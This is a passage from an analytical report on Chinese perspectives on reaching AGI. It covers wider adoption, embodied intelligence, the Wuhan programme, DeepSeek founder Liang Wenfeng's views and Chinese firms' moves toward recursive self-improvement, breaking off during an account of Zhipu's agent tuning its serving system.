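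Economists as well as engineers support the claim that use improves the technology. Huang Zhuo, an economist at Peking University, and Zhou Ding, a colleague at its Changsha institute, argue in China Electronics News (2026) that each deployment contributes to the next round of improvement. They propose that leading firms open up real factories, feed the resulting data back into models and then deploy the improved models. In a later report on consumers, CAICT similarly claims that real demand and the data people generate advance the technology.

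CAICT's industry report contains an example of demand improving a service. After DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in early 2025, cloud companies had to cope with a surge of users. CAICT tracked 11 Chinese platforms that offered the model. Between February and September, the share of requests that succeeded rose from 87% to over 99%, and the wait for the first piece of an answer fell from about three seconds to one. These figures measure how quickly and reliably the platforms ran the model, not whether it became more intelligent.

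Using a model can also make it more accurate at its specific task. A steel company gave a prediction model a few months of data from one rolling line, and the model's accuracy in predicting the steel's width to within two millimetres rose by 5%, to 83%. The improvement is valuable to a steelworks but seems unlikely to help anyone build a better general model.

CAICT makes a more ambitious version of the claim, arguing that large models are moving from an age of human data to an "age of experience" (经验时代), in which they learn by acting, making mistakes and trying again. If that is right, a country that uses AI in more real settings could give its models more to learn from. Yet CAICT's examples of systems that improve themselves this way include Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code. Both learn by running and scoring computer programs, which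 a lab can do on its own computers without deploying AI in industry.

Data from AI use also needs work before models can be trained on it. When CAICT assessed datasets at several large state-owned companies, it found missing details, repetition, narrow sources and material unrelated to the business. It calls data quality the bottleneck for specialised industrial models. Huang and Zhou put AI adoption among larger industrial firms at over 30%, but they admit that many smaller firms do not know how to use AI, cannot afford it or do not dare to use it.

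Funding is another weak point. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), text models and general assistants earn Chinese labs little revenue at home, and foreign demand now drives their growth. Cheap AI benefits the firms and people who use it, but heavy use at home will not fund the labs' next models if it brings in so little.

If use does improve AI, it could also create a compounding lead of its own. An article in People's Tribune (2026) argues that an advantage in one link of the chain, such as the model, does not necessarily last, and that to keep it a company must connect its technology to users, applications and the data they generate. The article is about consumer products, where whichever company controls access to users may hold a lasting advantage. Such a lead would not automatically go to China, because American companies also have enormous numbers of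 users. According to figures CAICT cites, Google processed about 42 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day in October 2025, compared with 30 trillion for ByteDance's cloud business.

### If AI research is the most valuable use

Qian explains that if automating AI research decides the contest, then Chinese work on robots, open-source models and wide adoption looks largely irrelevant to who wins. Even large efficiency gains in industries such as steel would not make up for a slower start on automating AI research, because that speeds up every other use of AI.

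Whether wider use of AI can make up for a lag in capability depends on whether capability growth speeds up. In the first section's hypothetical example, one lab is six months behind the other. Suppose the follower's country uses AI three times as widely as the leader's, and a country's gain from AI is its capability multiplied by how widely people use it. If capability grows at the fixed rate, the leader's AI is always 1.4 times as capable as the follower's, so the follower's country always gains about twice as much. If growth speeds up, the leader's AI is 2.8 times as capable by month 21, which nearly cancels the threefold advantage in use, and the leader's country moves ahead soon afterwards. The follower's country would find it hard to regain the lead through adoption, because a country already at 90% adoption has little room to increase it.

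The example overstates the advantage of having the best model, because a better model does not always produce a proportionate gain. A steelworks that needs to predict the width of a steel strip does not need a model with superhuman mathematical ability. But the example still shows that the application-first view works best if progress is steady, and that it could fail if AI speeds up its own development.

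Gong, Ren and Yang did not address this objection in their remarks and essay. Ren came close when he said that AI had cut the workload of software engineers like Huawei's by about 30%, and that the cut might reach 60% to 70%. An American lab would see those numbers as a sign of faster AI research, but Ren turned to how slowly society should automate so that workers can retrain. The State Council likewise lists software with finance, law and logistics as a service industry that should adopt agents.

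One possible reply is that research is already among the uses that China wants to spread. Science comes first among the six fields of AI Plus, and Qian has found state-backed labs using the programme to justify work aimed at AGI. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, told a forum hosted by the State Council's Development Research Center in March 2026 that scientific discovery was the best use of AI and its ultimate test. He also wanted AI to improve itself through faster iteration. But accepting this reply means giving up much of the application-first position, because if research is the best use of AI, the quality of the best model and the computing power to run experiments both matter a great deal.

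Yang and others would reply that computing power matters less than Americans think, because scarcity has pushed Chinese engineers towards more efficient methods. Zhang Yutong, president of the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, said at Davos that her company had built a model comparable to the best with 1% of the resources of leading labs. She has an obvious interest in making that comparison. Efficient methods help a follower catch up only if the leader cannot use them too, and it is difficult to stop the leader from using them when Chinese companies publish so much of their work.

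Ren's remarks on history offer a better reply. He noted that hydroelectric turbines, railways, steamships and textile machinery all came from the West, and that China now makes very advanced turbines. China got rich by adopting inventions made elsewhere, and a lag of several months in AI would be short by comparison. This argument holds only if China can buy, copy or rebuild what the leader has before the gap does serious harm. China had decades to do that with turbines, and turbines, unlike self-improving AI, do not help design their successors.

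## The view that general intelligence must learn from the physical world

Many senior Chinese scientists expect AI to reach human-level intelligence, partly by improving itself. But they doubt that AI can reach that level just by writing better software. They think a machine has to act in the physical world and learn from the results. They call this embodied intelligence (具身智能, jushen zhineng).

People who hold this view mainly object that large language models learn from people's descriptions of the world, which leave a lot out. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from leading Chinese researchers. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, goes further and calls embodied intelligence the only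 way for AI to keep developing. The paper *Embodied Intelligence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues), whose lead author lectured the Politburo in 2025, also describes agents that keep learning from what they perceive, decide and do.

### Zhang Peng's loop

Zhang Peng is chief executive of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which makes the GLM family of models. He described how an embodied AI could improve itself in an interview shortly before the company went public. Qian quotes him and finds parts of the same scheme across Chinese AI. Suppose a robot has to pick up a full glass of water:

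1. **Perception.** The model combines language with images and other inputs, so it can recognise the glass and see that it is full.
2. **Prediction.** A world model, which represents how the surroundings respond to actions, predicts whether a light grip will hold the glass or let it slip.
3. **Action.** The robot's hand grips the glass and lifts.
4. **Feedback.** If the glass slips when the world model predicted that it would hold, the system adjusts its model and tries again.

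Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, makes a related argument, that static data can only contain what people have already expressed.

This is self-improvement in a weaker sense than I. J. Good's. The robot updates its own model but doesn't design a successor, and a robot that gets better at lifting glasses does not necessarily get better at learning. For the gains to compound, each round of learning would have to make the next one more productive. Hannas and colleagues suggest this might happen because a more skilful machine can do more to its surroundings and so has more to learn from. Researchers at Tsinghua University have so far only proposed a "self-evolving" system that would also revise its own memory, goals and physical abilities.

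### Where the scientists differ

They agree that AI must deal with the physical world, but not on when or why.

| Who | The path to AGI | When the body comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo, Tsinghua University | Language models interact with people, then agents with a virtual world, then robots with the physical world | Last |
| Zhu Songchun, Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | An agent with its own values grows up among people | From the start, though the body can be simulated |
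| Andrew Yao, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Large models remain the core of all later advances | Straight after language models |
| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI combines general and specialist abilities, and finally learns through physical presence | Last |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | World models learn to predict the next state of the world instead of the next word | Once a world model can guide it |

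Zhang Bo has worked on this view the longest. He took up AI in 1978, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI's Next Leap* (2024), and began working on embodied AI in the 1980s. He objects that most approaches treat thinking as separate from the body and its environment. Yet his first two stages need no robots. Yao, a Turing Award winner who has also warned about the dangers of AI, and Zhou also leave much for large models to do. If any of these three is right, an American lab that works only on software could still lead for most of the way to general intelligence.

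Zhu Songchun disagrees with the American labs much more deeply. He taught for many years at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China in 2020. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that he compared Chinese work on large language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Some of his reasons have become less convincing, particularly his claim that such models lack mathematical reasoning.

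Zhu's alternative is Tong Tong, a virtual girl. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he explains that her world began as a small room with toys on a table. His team then gave her an apartment, a family with a younger brother, a kindergarten and finally a town, where she had to question different people to work out who was responsible for an incident. ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk Zhu gave in 2025, describes any general AI by its cognitive architecture (C), its skills (U) and its values (V). The values give Tong Tong desires and goals, from which she makes plans. Zhu calls this "small data for large tasks", and contrasts it with training on huge amounts of data for small tasks. *The Tong Test*, a paper by his team, therefore proposes to judge AGI by how well it copes with physical rules and social norms.

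Zhu's emphasis on values also has a political side. In July 2026, his institute wrote that Chinese values and ethics come closer to the ultimate social ethics of an evolving human civilisation, and tied its research to them. Hannas and colleagues think the values would partly help keep AI in line with the Communist Party's priorities.

### The Wuhan programme

Wuhan, an industrial city in central China, is testing a version of these ideas on a large scale. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) traces the programme to two groups from Beijing. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "general artificial intelligence" that would bring AI into the city's industry, commerce and research. By September 2024 its computing centre reportedly served 300 companies and had helped develop more than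 200 applications.

The second group set up a Peking University institute in Wuhan in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society meant to contain millions of people. The developers combine data on individuals, groups and public services, and let simulated people interact so that officials can see the likely effects of a policy. In October 2024 Zhu said the simulator could help manage very large cities, for instance by monitoring how people move around.

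Hannas and colleagues argue that the programme is also meant to train the AI. As the AI helps to run the city, it learns from the city, and its developers hope that this broad experience will turn it into AGI. A national rollout would add to the training. This idea is a much more ambitious version of Yang Jianlei's claim that AI gets smarter the more people use it.

There is good evidence that Wuhan is using AI widely, but little that this brings AGI closer. The study gives figures for companies and computing power but none for gains in a model's general ability. Most of its quotations from the developers are about governing a city. A simulator could be very useful for planning or surveillance without becoming more intelligent.

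### What it would mean for a race

If AGI has to learn from physical experience, a lead in AI should compound slowly. A program can run and score thousands of small coding experiments in the time a robot takes to tidy one room. Ord's condition for runaway growth is that each cycle of improvement takes less time than the last, which is hard to achieve when a cycle includes moving real objects. The race would be more like the fixed-rate example in the first section, in which the follower never falls proportionally further behind the leader.

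Many robots can learn at once, however, and share what they learn. Beijing's city government wants about 10,000 embodied robots in use by 2027. If each practised a ten-minute task around the clock, they would make 1.44 million attempts a day, as many as a single robot would make in about 27 years. But using more robots would not shorten tests that depend on the passage of time, such as whether a joint will last a year.

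Manufacturing would therefore matter more, because the country with the most robots at work would collect the most experience. A lead could still reinforce itself, since better robots would sell better and bring in more data, but only as fast as factories could build them. China would be in a strong position. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Beijing's strategy as a bet that "true AI dominance" will come from machines that operate by themselves in the physical world. Qian is more cautious and thinks the government probably backs embodied AI because the workforce is shrinking, though officials could support the same robots for either reason.

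By contrast, in the earlier *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) took the "first mover advantage" (先发优势) sought in China's 2017 AI plan to imply an ever-widening gap, because AI might produce better versions of itself. That explanation is the researchers' own, and a first-mover advantage can also mean getting established in a market before others.

Simulated experience might be enough. Chinese researchers use "embodiment" for virtual bodies as well as physical ones, and Tong Tong runs in a simulation. Simulations can run faster than real time, and more chips can run more of them. If skills learned this way carry over to the real world, the loop again depends mostly on software and computing power, and much of the advantage China gets from manufacturing disappears. Hannas and colleagues say it is still hard to tell how well Chinese researchers have managed this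 transfer.

Physical AI is also immature. Hao, Tang and Zheng (2026) of Tianjin University write that good data are hard to collect and that large models for robots are hard to build and train. BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, told a conference in June 2026 that robots still generalise poorly and that widespread use in homes would take a long time (China Securities Journal, 2026). Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University expects physical AI to have a breakthrough like ChatGPT's in about five years (Ge, 2026). If AI software starts improving rapidly before then, China's advantage in robots could come too late to matter.

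### Chip shortages and the advance of software

Qian argues that this theory of AGI suits China's circumstances. If AGI comes from automating coding and AI research, China's shortage of chips is a central weakness. But if it depends on robots and factories, China has what it needs, and a longer timetable gives it time to make better chips. Chinese researchers therefore have an incentive to favour the second theory. Qian suspects American labs of a similar bias towards the first, since they have plenty of chips and fewer factories.

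The incentive is real, but it cannot have produced the theory, which is older than the chip shortage. Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI in the 1980s, Zhu has advocated "small data" since 2010, and the Wuhan platform dates from 2021. The United States did not impose broad controls on AI chips until October 2022. The shortage more plausibly helps explain why companies and officials have since adopted an idea that some scientists already held. Qian also allows for this, and thinks that constraint, policy and sincere belief probably developed together.

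China may still need chips even if it follows this theory. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang reports that BAAI's Emu3.5 model got better at predicting physical events as his colleagues increased its size, data and computing power. If world models improve with scale as language models do, the side with more chips will have an advantage there too.

Software progress in 2026 is a bigger problem for the theory. Chan and colleagues reported that by August, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. An AI system does not need a body to write training code, run an experiment and read the score. So even if AGI needs a body, AI research may not, and a compounding lead depends on AI research. An AI that became an excellent researcher could then design better simulators and robots, which would also speed up learning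 from the physical world.

Defenders of embodiment can reply that skill at coding does not carry over to everything else. Yu Qian, chairman of the self-driving company QCraft, told China Securities Journal that AI had almost entered the age of AGI in the digital world but still drove far worse than people. His company sells driving systems, but the contrast is fair. AI's uneven abilities are a good argument against calling today's systems fully general, though they do not show that a lead in software would stay small.

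Some Chinese labs are pursuing software self-improvement anyway, without calling it that. In February 2026, for example, the start-up MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code. Qian warns that observers who look only for American terms will miss such work.

### Who has changed their mind

Huang Tiejun, BAAI's founder, has changed his public position the most. According to Hannas and colleagues' January 2025 study of Chinese critiques, he named three paths to AGI: large models trained on data, embodied models and emulation of the brain. He thought AGI would depend on integrating them, and wanted AI to process information from several senses in real time. In the 2026 interview, he said that predicting the next token, the method behind language models, leads to AGI. He also said that AGI already exists to some extent, if the term doesn't require self-awareness.

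Huang still thinks that AI needs to learn about the physical world. He said that language data are running out and that today's models have learned little about materials, such as whether a wall is concrete, wood or glass. But he now proposes training them on scientific measurements as well as images, video and robot actions, all with the same method. Recorded measurements are much easier to collect in bulk than live experience, so his newer view gives less reason to expect slow progress.

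Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, may be moving in the same direction. He used to argue that human-level AI had to be "embodied in the world". TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told staff the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term profit. His four priorities were long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and safety. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* explains "fully self-training" as AI systems creating new knowledge by training against each other. None of the four priorities requires a robot, but Tang did not renounce his earlier view, and Zhipu has also begun to invest in physical AI.

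Zhu has not changed his view, and his institute was still promoting "small data, big tasks" in July 2026. That month Gong Ke, who had said at Davos that spreading AI was a higher priority than AGI, told the Global Times that AI was entering a new stage of embodied, physical intelligence.

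## What DeepSeek's founder and other start-up founders say about AGI

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, also expects AI to end up in robots, but only after it has learned to build its own successors. His path to AGI is closer to the one American labs describe than to the embodied route that many Chinese scientists prefer. But Liang has doubted since 2023 that anyone can keep a technical lead for long. He agrees that AI will speed up AI research, but rejects the argument that this will let the leader pull further ahead.

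### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. Both of his known press interviews were with Waves (暗涌), part of the Chinese news company 36Kr. In the May 2023 interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), Liang said the hedge fund wanted to build large AI models mainly out of curiosity. He suspected that human thinking is a process of language. If so, AGI might grow out of language models, and he wanted to find out.

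He had already spent a lot of money on this curiosity. By 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, High-Flyer had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, although Liang said trading alone would have needed only a few.

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* gives the second interview, from July 2024, in English. "Our destination is AGI," Liang said. He thought it could take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. DeepSeek had bet on three routes: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images and other inputs as well as text), and natural language. He compared mathematics and code to the game of Go because a computer can check the answers, so a model can teach itself to a high level. He admitted his staff did not agree on a roadmap.

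In both interviews Liang played down the advantage of being ahead. In 2023 he said that it was hard to build a crushing technical lead quickly, because everyone was working from the same published papers and code. He expected both large companies and start-ups to have their own language models within a year, and by July 2024 China had seven start-ups building them. In 2024 he went further, saying that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that others were catching up with OpenAI even though it kept its methods secret.

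But he thought some leads could last. Asked whether technology could create a real gap, he cited Nvidia. Its chips hold no secrets in theory, he said, but a rival would have to build a team from scratch and then catch up with the next generation, so Nvidia's moat "remains quite wide". He also said that the real gap between China and the United States was the difference between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed.

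### The leaked investor meeting of 2026

Liang has said very little in public since then. The best evidence of his current views is a transcript, leaked in July, of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026. Li and Wen (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in a closed meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes?"), report that an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. DeepSeek did not reply to their questions, and EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) repeats a report that the company has not officially confirmed the transcript. But DeepSeek paused its next funding round within days of the leak, which makes a forgery unlikely.

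Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase:

1. **Chain of thought.** In 2025 models became more capable by reasoning at length before they answered.
2. **Agents.** In 2026 models took on longer tasks and used tools to complete them.
3. **Continual learning.** A model will keep learning from its work, as an employee does, so that people no longer have to supply the whole context each time.
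4. **Self-iteration.** The model can then do almost anything a person can, including developing a more advanced version of itself. Liang called this a "singularity" (奇点).
5. **Embodiment.** AI enters the physical world and does housework or looks after the elderly.

Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen also put embodied AI last, but they treat it as a stage on the way to general intelligence, whereas Liang places it after AI can already do nearly everything people do.

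The fourth step is recursive self-improvement, and DeepSeek has begun to plan around it. In Momentum Works' English version of the questions and answers, *full transcript of deepseek founder liang wenfengs fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says the next model should first of all be useful to DeepSeek's own developers, so that they can build the version after it faster. He calls this the fastest route to AGI, but he does not expect a sudden jump. He told one investor that AGI "has no critical point, but it is non-linear", because AI can speed up research on AI.

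Liang said AI was already very useful in DeepSeek's research, but only alongside humans, and that half of the company's core researchers were labelling data. He gave no date for continual learning and said nobody had found a method that really worked.

His views have changed in one important way since 2024, when multimodality was one of his three bets. By 2026 he considered it a component that was important for consumer products but not part of intelligence itself, according to the Chinese outlet Elsewhere (2026), which collected 52 of his remarks from the meeting. He also ruled out work on video generation and on world models, which several other Chinese labs regard as a main path to AGI. He now considered coding agents the most important thing to build.

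### Why Liang expects leads to fade

Liang told the investors that Anthropic had a first-mover advantage in coding agents but should lose it soon, and that OpenAI and Google would probably take turns leading. Still, he ranked time second, after cost, among the things that separate AI companies, and said that being a few months earlier or later makes a difference.

Two of Liang's other beliefs make up most of the case for a compounding American lead. He says that China lacks compute, the advantage most likely to make a lead compound, and that this shortage accounts for every other difference between Chinese and American AI. He also believes that AI will speed up AI research. Yet he told investors that China would cut the gap to six months and then to three, with a fraction of the compute, according to Lin (2026), *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出* ("Contents of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour closed meeting with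 investors leak").

Some of his remarks suggest how he might resolve this tension. He said that exploratory work on problems like continual learning uses few chips and needs ideas, and compared it to a lucky dip in which anyone might draw the prize. If the next big step depends on one good idea, a lab with few chips could be the first to take it. But it would struggle to stay ahead, because a richer lab that learned the idea could apply it on a larger scale.

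His remarks on Nvidia contain a better argument. In 2024 he used Nvidia as his example of a company with a wide moat. In 2026 he said that the moat around CUDA, the software that ties programmers to Nvidia's chips, was rapidly falling apart because AI can write the code that a rival system needs. AI therefore helps followers copy as well as helping leaders invent. This could keep a lead small even while research accelerates, as long as the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's. If the leader's AI were much better, the leader would gain more from AI than the follower would.

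Liang's remark about Anthropic does not settle whether the first lab to reach self-iteration would stay in front either. He was talking about today's coding tools and comparing American companies that can all buy a great many chips. None of the investors' questions that Momentum Works published were about whether such a lead would last. Liang was also asking his backers for 50 billion yuan, so he could hardly tell them that DeepSeek would never catch up with the Americans. He had less reason to tell them that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all of their money, so that admission deserves more trust than his promise to close the gap.

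### Why DeepSeek gives its models away

DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. In 2024 Liang called this "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that researchers like to see others build on their work. He also promised that DeepSeek would not follow OpenAI in switching to closed models.

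By 2026 Liang was also defending free release on business grounds. DeepSeek sets its prices to earn back the cost of a batch of servers in about ten months. Liang said outside firms running the same model had higher costs and could not make money at that price. He concluded that free release took no revenue from DeepSeek, although it would if the company wanted a hundredfold profit. He also expected AI to make up perhaps a tenth of the economy one day, and thought any company that tried to keep all the gains would not last. Taking less, he argued, would make DeepSeek fewer enemies and improve its chances of reaching AGI. He offered to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot do better.

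Liang has acted in line with these statements. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets others use them commercially for free. Liang told the investors that the public versions are the same as those DeepSeek runs itself.

DeepSeek's open release of its models is some evidence that Liang does not think the first lab to build self-improving AI would win for good, since a founder who thought so would be unlikely to give his best models to rivals. But a lab that is behind also loses less by publishing, and it gains users and goodwill. DeepSeek has not yet had to decide whether to release a model that could do its researchers' jobs.

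### Conviction and money

For a long time, talk of AGI did not help Chinese founders raise money. Liang said in 2023 that venture capital firms wanted to sell their stakes quickly and that his emphasis on research put them off, so High-Flyer funded DeepSeek. In a written debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025, one side recalls that the investor Zhu Xiaohu had called believers in AGI "delusional" a year earlier. In February 2025 Zhu said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. Liang's statements before then are better evidence of his convictions than anything he or others have said since, because they lost him support.

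Investors now put a high price on DeepSeek's AGI ambitions. In November 2026 the company completed a second funding round of 100 to 105.5 billion yuan, which valued it at about 615.5 billion yuan (roughly $91 billion at the exchange rate in Lin's report), according to IT Home's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) ("DeepSeek closes new funding round of over 100 billion yuan, with Liang Wenfeng keeping absolute control"). In May Liang had suggested that sales to businesses might bring in a few hundred million dollars this year. Even if revenue reached a billion dollars, the valuation would be about 91 times that amount, so it depends mostly on expected future growth.

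Some of what he told them sounds like a sales pitch. *Elsewhere* quotes him as saying that he is certain to achieve AGI as long as his team stays together, a bold claim given that he has no working method for the next step. He also said DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped.

But Liang has also risked his own money, investing about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan raised in the first funding round, and he still controls about 67% of the company. He told investors that full commercialization was a long way off. DeepSeek also neglects its products in ways an ordinary start-up would not. Liang said that at one point the company hardly wanted to keep its chatbot users, and that fixing the model's tendency to make things up is a low priority for him. Researchers spend about half their time on whatever interests them.

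DeepSeek's research has so far followed the steps Liang set out, in order. In September 2026 Liang and more than 130 others published a paper on DSec, the system in which DeepSeek trains and tests agents. The Taiwanese financial site Anue reports that DSec runs over 380,000 sandboxes (sealed-off practice environments) at once during peak use. More recently, the company's focus may have begun to widen. Anue also cites reports from mainland China that DeepSeek started hiring for embodied AI in mid-November, which is early for a step that Liang put last. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* ("Liang Wenfeng comes down from the mountain: what is DeepSeek looking for?") describes him as moving from work on models to looking at many outside projects. With so much new money, DeepSeek may be able to start on several steps at once.

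ChinaTalk thinks Liang sincerely holds an unusual worldview, and notes that he does not sound as if he is racing against time. It also found that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Others at DeepSeek have raised them. *Does China care about AGI?* (Kyle Chan, 2026) mentions a senior researcher there who warned in 2025 that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years.

### Yang Zhilin and Yan Junjie

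Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Kyle Chan reports that Yang chose the company's name because he saw AGI as a "moonshot". By early 2025 Yang had also called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", according to ChinaTalk. In these remarks he does not define AGI, predict when it will be achieved, or say that the first company to reach it would keep its lead.

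Moonshot's conduct is consistent with his ambition but does not prove it. Qian reports that the company is investing heavily in coding agents, which would help it automate research but are also among the easiest AI products to sell. Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, came closer to addressing whether a lead can last. Her claim at Davos about the company's efficiency implies that a rich leader can't rely on its chips to stop others from catching up.

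Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, has said more about the route to AGI. Qian reports that Yan considers AGI inherently multimodal, and Yan explained this approach again in a podcast interview that Kyle Chan, writing in February 2026, called recent. He disagrees with Liang, who now regards multimodality as only a component. Yan's view also matches what MiniMax has long built, so the business may have shaped his view as much as his view shaped the business.

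Yan has also compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling year-long retreat in the 1930s. The comparison suggests that endurance matters more than speed, though it gives no timetable. It also works well as a slogan, because Chinese audiences would know the Long March as a story that ends in victory.

Yan's aims are the least clear of the three founders'. Yan's company, MiniMax, listed its shares in Hong Kong in early 2026, and Qian found that other Chinese companies see it as purely commercial, with no ambition to build AGI. Yet AI writes most of MiniMax's new code, which could be a way to speed up its AI research or, as at any software company, to save money.

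The founders who still talk about AGI are those whose companies still build their own large models. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI had backed away from doing so by early 2025. Kyle Chan finds that even the founders who continue do not give timelines as short as their American counterparts', and that Chinese discussion of AGI generally lacks the idea that the winner takes all.

### Meetings with officials

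In January 2025 Liang attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang, where the government invited him to comment on its policies. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes how young he looked among the grey-haired academics, officials and state-company heads. Within weeks Liang met Xi Jinping. Yan met Li Qiang in early 2026, shortly after MiniMax's listing.

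The invitations show that China's leaders value these companies and want to be seen with them. They also gave both founders a chance to explain AGI to the premier, but there is no sign that they changed his mind. Liang's meeting was reportedly about the government's annual work report. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that the finished report promoted AI Plus, the wide use of large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI. When Xi met business leaders, hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD got the best seats.

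Official favour can also be short-lived. Li Qiang's predecessor, Li Keqiang, praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, but regulators later acted against the company.

The Chinese government has not made the founders its spokesmen on AGI either. In September 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that both companies would brief the council on the risks of AI. The state news agency Xinhua's account of the meeting named four invited speakers, none of them from a Chinese company, and gave China's position in the words of its ambassador.

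Liang told his investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, since the Party can put pressure on DeepSeek whether or not it funds the company. A state fund for the AI industry did join the first funding round soon afterwards. After the second round, it held only 0.39% of DeepSeek, according to Chuanguan News' *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's stake diluted as DeepSeek's top five shareholders come to light"). The state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom also invested, but through a partnership that Liang controls.

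## Chinese companies and researchers working on self-improving AI

In September 2026 Zhipu announced through the Hong Kong stock exchange that it was raising money for recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which its current GLM model would help train the next one. Liang Wenfeng had privately described a similar step for DeepSeek in May.

### From a rare term to a stated goal

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), talked about self-improving AI before it became a common topic in China. In a September 2025 speech he called AGI a certainty and the starting point for superintelligence. He described three stages. AI first learns from what people have written. It then helps people by using tools and carrying out tasks. Finally it surpasses people by learning directly from the physical world and helping to upgrade its own training systems, data and architecture. In a 2026 speech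 he named recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the path to superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing and would profit if demand for it grew sharply, but Wu could have promoted cloud computing without mentioning RSI.

Luo Fuli leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models. In March 2026, she told policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. According to Chow, she added that developers could already see a practical way to achieve it.

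In February, MiniMax claimed that AI writes 80% of its new code. The figure is weak evidence of how close the company is to self-improving AI, because people may still decide what to build and judge whether it works.

In June, Chow wrote that Chinese companies were only beginning to discuss recursive self-improvement (RSI). An Economic Observer essay that Huxiu republished in July said the obscure concept had suddenly become the focus of the AI world. In September, TMTPost's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* ("AI giants hit the brakes together, but true RSI is still far off") described RSI as a hot term in research, engineering and fundraising.

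Interest in self-improving AI came partly from the United States, where Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had described AI that helped build AI. Technical progress was another reason. Qu Ao (瞿骜), a former member of ByteDance's Seed research team, told TMTPost that agents had become good enough at programming to read code, change it, run it, check the result and try again for a long time without help. In his view, this turned self-improvement from a concept into an engineering problem.

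Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement (RSI) "a very plain idea". The basic mechanism is plain, since any software company would like its tools to help write better tools, but making the gains grow from one round to the next is much harder.

Some Chinese researchers had automated parts of the work before the term caught on. In 2025 a team from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a system that searches for new architectures, the basic designs of neural networks. AI agents proposed a design, wrote the code, trained a small model and analysed the result before proposing the next one. After 1,773 experiments the team reported 106 designs that beat the human-made ones it had chosen for comparison. But the winning designs did not run the next round of the search, so the system got better at producing architectures but did not produce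 better agents to run the search. Industry has since followed, and Huxiu reports that agents at Kuaishou, a short-video company, now help to propose changes, write the code and test new versions against old ones on live users.

### How Zhipu's agent tuned its servers

Zhipu has published the most detailed Chinese example of self-improving AI. On 17 September 2026 its founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, described how an AI agent had helped speed up the system that runs one of the company's models. Ifanr's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) ("Zhipu's first RSI result: GLM builds GLM on 100,000 domestic cards") gives the fullest account.

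A trained model needs a serving system, the software that divides users' requests among thousands of chips and returns the answers. Zhipu wanted to serve GLM-5.3-Flash from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. The chips were short of memory, and the connections between them were slow. Some of the low-level software the engineers needed did not exist, and they often had to guess what the documentation meant. The model also had to handle images and up to a million tokens of text at once.

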